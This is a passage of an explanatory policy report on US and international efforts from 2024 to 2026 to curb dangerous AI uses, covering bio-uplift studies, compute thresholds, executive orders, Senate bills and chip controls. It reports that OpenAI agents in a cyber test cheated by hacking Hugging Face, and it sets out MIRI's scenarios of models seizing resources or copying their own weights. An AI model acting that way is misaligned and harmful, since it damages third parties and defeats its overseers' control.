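# Preventing dangerous uses of advanced AI: the US and international policy debates of 2024 and the place of hardware controls

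## What dangers were governments trying to prevent, and where could they step in?

In the policy debates of 2024, "advanced AI" mostly meant frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer questions, write software and help plan work in almost any field, some of it dangerous. A model that helps a student rescue a failing cell culture may also help someone grow a pathogen, and a model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for a thief. Governments wanted to block the harmful uses and keep the rest. They were choosing among duties on the companies that develop models, limits on publishing models, export controls on AI chips, identity checks on customers who rent computing power, and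 controls inside the chips themselves.

President Joseph Biden's executive order of October 2023 is representative of governments' concerns. It singled out models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Attackers face different obstacles in each case. A group that wants a nuclear bomb lacks fissile material, which no chatbot can supply. A poisoner or bioterrorist needs ingredients, equipment and practical skill. A hacker needs mainly skill and time, and software can provide both. Loss of control requires no attacker, because an AI system might pursue a goal in ways its operators did not authorize and cannot stop.

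### The evidence in early 2024

The best-known experiments of the time dealt with biology, where the fear was that a model would fill a gap in an attacker's knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with botulinum toxin and failed because its members did not understand the bacterium. Whether an LLM would have helped them is a question of what researchers call "uplift", meaning how much better people do with a model than with what they already had, which in practice is the internet.

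In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at RAND, an American research organization, tried to measure the risk by having researchers play the attackers. Twelve teams of three were each assigned one of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two LLMs from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan. Four biologists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The "viability" score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, so that strong biology could not make up for poor logistics.

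The teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.22 points about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the satisfactory range. Three extra teams with different backgrounds also took part, and one of them, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, earned the highest score of all 15 teams. Judging from its chat logs, this team appears to have scored well because it read the scientific literature diligently, though its plan also didn't go through the final round of expert discussion, which had lowered every other team's marks.

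The comparison was very small, with eight teams against four, and Mouton and colleagues thought the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model. One of the two LLMs also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise tested the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions on five stages of making a biological threat, from choosing an agent to releasing it. On a 10-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference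 was statistically significant. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain could have come from the missing refusals rather than their expertise. OpenAI also acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, rightly argued that neither result was conclusive. Both experiments scored written responses and used models that are now several generations old. They gave some reason to think that the models of 2023 added little to what a search engine provides, but they could not rule out a moderate effect. They also did not address chemical weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. Governments that acted in 2024 were relying on a forecast about later models.

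### What researchers have found since

Later models did become much better at biology, at least on tests. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. At RAND itself, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon.

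*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether such scores carry over to laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The others could use the internet but not LLMs. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

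Some results suggested a smaller benefit. Among people with LLMs, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and people with LLMs tended to get further into each task before they stalled. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

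Results were quite different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices long written and programming problems in biology and found that those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison with experts, the novices with LLMs beat the experts. The study was small (10 people did the written tasks and 47 the programming), but its models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

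The laboratory trial of 2025 offers little reassurance about later models, because many participants went wrong at a step that doesn't depend on hands-on skill and that a better model might help with. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection and join them. The original analysis counted 56 participants with LLMs as having requested the right pieces, but many of those had requested several pieces, with the right ones somewhere among them. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants who had requested any material were using the wrong pieces, and four more were using the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did (41%). Choosing the pieces is a matter of reading sequences,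 which a model ought to be able to do, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A novice with a 2026 model would not necessarily succeed, since those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway.

Specialized software for designing proteins and predicting how viruses mutate is another route to harm, though it normally takes an expert to operate. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs as agents that could run programs on their own. The agents could operate two such tools, though most did so unreliably.

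Cyberattacks require no laboratory, and here the evidence has moved furthest. On August 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", a danger level in its internal safety rules. On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the designation, its first at that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

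- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish when given only a general goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

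OpenAI was assessing its own product against its own standard, so its results call for the usual caution. Still, a working attack on a browser is harder to dispute than a panel's score for a hypothetical plan. During one evaluation, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

There is now also a real, though limited, example of loss of control. Earlier in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test cheated by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a simulation of the situation with decoy targets. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and OpenAI reported that Astra never did. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were far from being a system that nobody can shut down, but they took harmful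 actions that no user had requested, a danger that in 2024 was supported mostly by argument.

### From the chip to the user

A company building a frontier model needs AI chips, which only a few firms in the world can design and manufacture to the required standard. Governments can use export controls to decide which countries and buyers may receive these chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers these controls.

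The chips go into a data center, which supplies the power, cooling and cabling to run thousands of them as one machine. Many developers rent this capacity from a cloud provider, and an export control on chips does not by itself stop a foreign customer from renting chips it is not allowed to buy. A government can partly address this by requiring providers to establish who their customers are, which is called a know-your-customer check.

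The next stage is the training run, in which the chips adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. At this stage, a government can require the developer to report the run or test the model for dangerous abilities. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a government can also require the developer to protect the weights from theft. The developer may also decide to publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Proposals to restrict publication arose because nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

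If the developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, the model enters deployment. Rules at this stage can require tests and safeguards before launch, or limit the riskiest abilities to approved customers, as OpenAI chose to do with Astra. The last stage is use. The provider can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, prosecutors can charge people who misuse the model, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, regardless of which model helped write them.

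Controls generally become more precise, but also easier to escape, as they move from the sale of chips to the use of models. A chip exporter can hardly know whether a buyer will design medicines or toxins. A provider that monitors conversations has a much better idea, but it sees only its own customers, and no provider sees what a person does with an open-weight model run at home.

### Training compute and compute thresholds

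A rule for "dangerous models" needs a way to identify them before anyone knows what they can do. In 2024, the usual measure was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. Biden's order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP.

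We can gauge the size of 10^26 operations using a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2024. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so we assume that 40% of this capacity goes to useful work. A day has 86,400 seconds.

- One chip in one day: 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP
- Chip-days for the whole run: 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million
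- Time on 25,000 chips: 2.9 million ÷ 25,000 ≈ 116 days

A single chip would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth of the time, so the same 25,000 chips would finish it in under 12 days. Because the threshold counts total operations, a developer cannot avoid it by using fewer chips for longer.

Developers can also estimate training compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiply by six. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would use about 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is therefore a practical trigger for a duty that must begin before training ends. Critics answer that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

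Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model fills two terabytes, the combined memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A thief with the weights could start running the model on those 25 chips, while training it took 25,000 chips over four months. Controls on chips therefore limit who can create a frontier model much more effectively than who can use one that has leaked.

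### Hardware measures and chip-level controls

A hardware measure is any policy that acts on AI chips or on access to them. Export controls and know-your-customer checks are hardware measures that don't require any change to the chip. They rely on licenses, customs officers, sales records and companies' compliance departments. Their weak point is diversion after the sale. An exporter can legally ship a chip to a permitted buyer, who then passes it to a forbidden one while the paperwork still shows the original buyer's address.

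A chip-level control, a narrower kind of hardware measure, is a function in the chip, its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) or its server that reports on or limits the chip's use. A chip might answer signals from a server at a known location, so that the delay in its reply shows roughly how far away it is. Another design would slow the chip down unless its owner regularly renewed a digital key. In principle, such a function stays with the chip wherever it goes, unlike a license on file in Washington. But it also has to withstand attempts to remove it by an owner with physical access to the chip.

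## What did the US government ask of AI developers by executive action?

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can't give them new legal powers, so an agency can make demands of private companies only under a law that Congress has already passed. For AI developers, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to keep the military supplied. The Act lets the president require reports from industry, inspect companies' records and take sworn testimony. The order mainly required AI developers to provide information.

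### What developers had to report

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order as published in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of weights, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Safeguards don't exempt a model. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about pathogens still meets the definition if it would answer them well after someone removed the refusals.

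To identify such models in advance, the order set technical conditions for the Commerce Department to use until it wrote its own. They covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data center whose machines connect at over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

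Specialized biology models use far less compute than general chatbots, so the main threshold would have missed nearly all of them. The threshold for biology models was a thousand times lower, and 25 chips of the H100's speed would cross it in about 116 days, which is within reach of a well-funded university laboratory. The cluster threshold was high by comparison, at 10^20 operations per second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. A company that trained a model past 10^26 FLOP on 25,000 H100s would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

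Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, and how they protected the runs and weights from theft or tampering. They also had to share the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior, and describe what they had done about the problems found. Owners of computing clusters had to report where their machines were and how much computing power they had.

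The duty to report test results was limited at first, because a developer that had conducted no tests had no results to report. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, issued guidance on red-teaming, the duty covered any tests developers had conducted on biological weapons, software flaws, self-replication and the use of software to influence events.

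The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose reporting requirements for cloud providers with foreign customers, and it called for a federal report on open-weight models.

### Making the reports routine

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, any American company or person who had crossed the model or cluster threshold, or planned to within six months, would notify BIS by email. BIS would reply with detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

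BIS also proposed changing the test for clusters. It would raise the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and drop the requirement that all the machines be in one data center, because a company could have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between two sites. Biological models would have a separate survey. Companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

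The reporting requirement was trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, despite the objection that it would burden a young industry. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large, though it expected the number to grow. It also estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

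The security of the reported information was a better reason for concern. Through the reports, one government office would have collected the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and a description of how each developer guarded its weights, just the information a foreign intelligence service would want. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The law would have required BIS to keep the answers confidential, but that would not have protected them from hackers.

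Critics of the order, many of them Republicans in Congress, also argued that Biden was stretching a law about military supplies into a power to regulate software. BIS's own explanation gives them some support, because it justified the reports largely by the needs of the defense industry. The government had to know whether to stimulate the development of models, and whether they were reliable and secure enough to put into military equipment. Preparing for adversaries who might misuse AI came last. But the Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of the industrial base, so a survey was much easier to defend than a licensing system would have been. The dispute was resolved politically before it reached a court. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation.

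### Disclosure without a veto

Neither the order nor the proposed rule let anyone halt a training run, forbid a model's release or demand better safeguards. If a developer had reported that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, BIS could have asked follow-up questions and other agencies could have begun to prepare. The penalties were for failing to report a dangerous model, so a developer that reported one promptly would have complied fully with the rule.

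Early warning would still have been useful, because a government that learns of a training run six months ahead has time to arrange tests or ask Congress for new powers. BIS also noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the system would have been in place before most of the models it was designed for existed.

The Biden administration relied on voluntary commitments for anything beyond reporting information. In July 2023, before the order, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share what they learned about risks, and protect their model weights. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments had no legal force, and each company could decide what counted as adequate testing.

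The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up within NIST after the order, was supposed to supply some independent expertise. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It could test a model and suggest improvements, but the company could ignore them. Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the industry's main point of contact for such testing and gave it 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models. The memorandum also assigned classified tests of nuclear and cyber risks to agencies with the right expertise, but didn't require any company to take part.

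### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually orders the DNA from a company. The company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and, if it finds a match, check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many suppliers already did this voluntarily. Biden's order called for a national screening framework, and the White House science office published one in April 2024. Laboratories that received federal research money would have to buy only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. Suppliers would at first check stretches of 200 genetic letters, and from October 2026 stretches of 50. The shorter length would make it harder to evade screening by ordering a dangerous sequence in small pieces.

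This measure targets misuse rather than AI, so it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model can do. It doesn't address cyberattacks, and a buyer without federal funding could avoid it by going to a supplier that didn't screen.

The purchasing rule was due to start in April 2025. In May, President Donald Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still recommended that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen.

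### What survived the change of president

According to a note in the U.S. Code, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS had not finalized its reporting rule, so the quarterly reports never began. Trump did not revoke the National Security Memorandum then, but he put it under review with Biden's other national security memoranda. He had nothing to revoke in the companies' 2023 commitments, which were only promises.

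In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with it. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term did not change any company's duties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

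The center is struggling. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said in November that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others hope that the White House's attention will bring more money.

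### The order of June 2026

Trump had revoked Biden's order as an obstacle to innovation, but his administration returned to the subject because models were getting better at hacking. On June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The three agencies would also decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reported that developers could then give the government access to such a model 30 days before its planned release.

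Biden's order used training compute to identify the models of concern, while Trump's uses measured ability. Measuring ability tests danger more directly, but it happens only after training, so the government loses the early warning that compute provided. The tests also leave out biology, and developers may decline to take part. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasizes that Trump's order expressly disclaims any power to require a license or advance approval for a model.

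It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures used in testing or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government has good reasons to keep the details of hacking tests secret but less reason to hide the program's rules, and without those rules outsiders can't tell which models the program covers.

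### The White House Accord and after

On September 29, 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents with AI agents, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The document is one page long. Each company agrees to:

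- monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that they don't break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and see that problems get fixed.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. It goes further than the 2023 commitments in some respects, since it gives a company's board a defined responsibility and brings in an auditor. But the government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the Accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The companies are to work out standards among themselves.

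Much therefore depends on the auditors, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they are ready. Researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world, and that the problem gets worse as groups of autonomous agents replace chatbots. Evaluators also have little power over the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest.

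Existing law may give the Accord a little more force than its text does. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. A company that publicly promises an audit and skips it could plausibly face a charge of deception. Arnold & Porter add that voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

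In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The task force began by telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

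By November the government was trying incentives instead. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that task force officials had urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that companies would report serious ones. The change makes some sense, because a company that expects punishment has a reason not to report incidents. It also means the government was still looking for a way to obtain safety information that Biden's order had required.

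The Accord got its first deadlines at a White House meeting on December 3, 2026. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

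## What did Congress and the states propose?

An old law let Biden make companies report on their models, but a power to stop a dangerous release would have needed a new law. Several groups of lawmakers tried to write one in 2024. Four senators proposed the most complete federal plan: the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. In a letter dated April 16 (U.S. Senate, 2024), they proposed that developers of the most powerful models guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Their plan covered hardware, development and deployment.

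The senators accepted that a determined person could already find much of the dangerous information online. They worried that a model would collect it in one place for people with no expertise. Most of their evidence was warnings from officials and scientists. On biology, they cited RAND's first report on its red-team exercise, published in 2023, rather than the full results, which showed no measurable benefit from an LLM. Those results didn't refute the senators' framework, which was meant for future models.

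### The Romney framework

The framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if they were general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Naming the specialized models achieved little, because the senators didn't copy the lower threshold that Biden's order had set for biology models.

At the hardware stage, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases and heavy use to an overseer, and identify and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. Because these duties would apply to sellers as well as cloud providers, they would also cover sales to developers that buy their own chips.

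At the development stage, a developer would have to notify the overseer before starting a training run. It would also have to build in safeguards against the four dangers and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the weights. The hardware reports would help the overseer check that developers gave notice, since a developer that did not report a training run might still appear in its supplier's records.

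The deployment stage differed most from Biden's order. A developer would need a license before releasing a frontier model, and the overseer would grant one only after evaluating the safeguards. Under a tiered system, a low-risk model could be released with open weights, while the developer of a riskier one might have to limit it to vetted customers. OpenAI later chose a similar limit for Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

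The senators offered four candidates for the overseer:

- a committee of several agencies, modeled on the one that reviews foreign investments for security risks (CFIUS);
- the Commerce Department, which already contained NIST and BIS;
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets;
- a new agency, on the grounds that frontier models don't fit any existing one.

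### The bill of December 2024

On December 19, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the Senate. They chose the Commerce Department to house an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would get $50 million in funding.

The office would design an evaluation, and each developer would run it on its own model and send in the results. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, calls this a "take-home test". The office would first estimate how capable a person is of creating a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model. The evaluation would then measure how much the model increased that capability. If the office decided to review the results, it would have 90 days to finish,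 and it could ban the release of a model with inadequate safeguards. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations could cost $1 million a day.

Even with those penalties, the bill was milder than the framework. The framework barred developers from releasing a model without a license, while the bill required the office to have a reason for any objection, and its sponsors promised a "presumption of approval". The bill also dropped the framework's tiers of release and its requirement to give notice before training. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to check only their foreign customers, recording who owned each business and where it would use the product. Owners of large data centers would report little more than their names and their buildings'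 locations.

The bill also didn't expressly require developers to wait until a review ended, although the secretary of commerce could have set timelines by regulation. A late ban would still work against a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it would be nearly useless once a model's weights were online.

The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later, and Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate. He had described the bill as a starting point for the incoming administration, which instead revoked Biden's order.

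### The neglect of loss of control

All four dangers in the Romney framework involved a person misusing a model. In *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a letter to Romney's office, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) welcomed the plan but objected that it covered only misuse. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of very capable AI systems. It argued that a model could cause a catastrophe even when its user is well-informed and means no harm. For instance, the model might attack other computers to obtain resources, or copy its own weights to a less secure location.

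The objection affects when to test as well as what to test for. A terrorist can't misuse a model that the developer hasn't released, unless someone steals it, so testing before release is a sensible way to prevent misuse. But a model that acts on its own can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. MIRI therefore wanted evaluations for "model autonomy" throughout development. It acknowledged that these would be harder than misuse tests. A misuse test checks whether a person can accomplish specific dangerous tasks with the model's help, while an autonomy test has to establish the full range of what the model can do.

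The sponsors didn't take this advice. Their bill instead barred the new office from requiring evaluations for any risks except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ones. This limit made the bill easier to defend against charges of overreach. But a later incident supports MIRI's argument. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking a test at the time, so a review before deployment would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

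MIRI also thought that the compute threshold would become outdated. It cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If that is right, a model that needed 10^26 operations in April 2024 would need an eighth as many, about 1.3 × 10^25, two years later. A fixed threshold would not cover the later model, even though it was just as dangerous. The framework called for regular reviews of the threshold. Under the bill, however, the secretary of commerce could only recommend changes to Congress, at least every two years, which is a slow way to keep the threshold current.

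### The Hawley and Blumenthal framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had suggested licenses before Romney's group did. Their one-page framework, released in September 2023, had a much wider reach. According to the text published by Blumenthal's office, an independent body would license "sophisticated general-purpose" models, with GPT-4 as the example, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risks, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company. The senators also wanted export controls on models and hardware to keep them from China, Russia and other adversaries.

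Under this plan, licensing would have started with products already on the market, almost all of which the 10^26 threshold excluded. The wider scope would have required a single agency to be competent at very different tests, such as whether a facial recognition system misidentifies suspects and whether a language model explains how to culture a pathogen. The page set no threshold for "sophisticated", so developers couldn't have known in advance who needed a license.

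Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced a narrower proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment. MacKenzie reports in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the tests would cover loss of control as well as weapons, and that the Energy Department would use the results to advise on further regulation.

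### The Senate roadmap and on-chip security

Romney's group had addressed its letter to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, which had consulted more than 150 experts the previous autumn. In May 2024 the working group published its conclusions as a "roadmap" for the Senate's committees. The roadmap's most concrete goal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. On dangerous models, the working group mostly asked committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before release, when it should restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and when a system would be dangerous enough to classify like nuclear secrets. The group preferred rules based on what a model can do, with substitute measures where tests aren't good enough.

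Chip-level controls appear once in the roadmap, on page 19. The group encouraged committees to investigate whether the government needed new legal powers to deal with AI, and whether it would be feasible to build security mechanisms into the most advanced AI chips. It didn't recommend such mechanisms, specify what they should do, or set a deadline for an answer. Still, the majority leader and three colleagues from both parties had put the idea on the Senate's agenda. Few people noticed, and Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, listed the recommendations at length but left out the one about chips.

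In *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, asked Congress to require chips with secure hardware for training advanced systems and to make such hardware a condition of export licenses for restricted countries. It also asked for money for BIS to develop on-chip controls. It suggested scrutinizing any model that met at least one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 operations used in training, 100 billion weights or a high score on a test of dangerous abilities. The rules could then still cover a capable model trained with unusually little compute.

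Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, found that IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, while civil liberties and consumer groups thought it favored innovation over safety. The most common complaint was its lack of detail. Schumer replied that the committees were supposed to supply the details, and he hoped for bipartisan laws before the end of the year. Members of Congress introduced bills on parts of the problem, including the ENFORCE Act on exports of models, the Remote Access Security Act on rented chips and, in 2025, the Chip Security Act on checking where chips are. But no general law on frontier models passed in 2024.

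### California's SB 1047

California came much closer to enacting a law. Most leading American developers have their headquarters there, so a state law could affect the whole industry. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August.

Until 2027, the bill covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute figure (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The cost condition was meant to reassure small companies, but it would have weakened the law over time. On chips of the H100's speed, used at 40% of capacity, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.44 an hour, the same training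 run would cost less than $100 million and the law would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

Wiener's bill covered "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Unlike the Romney framework, it also counted similar harm from a model acting with little human supervision. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, such as from a library book.

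Developers of covered models would have had to:

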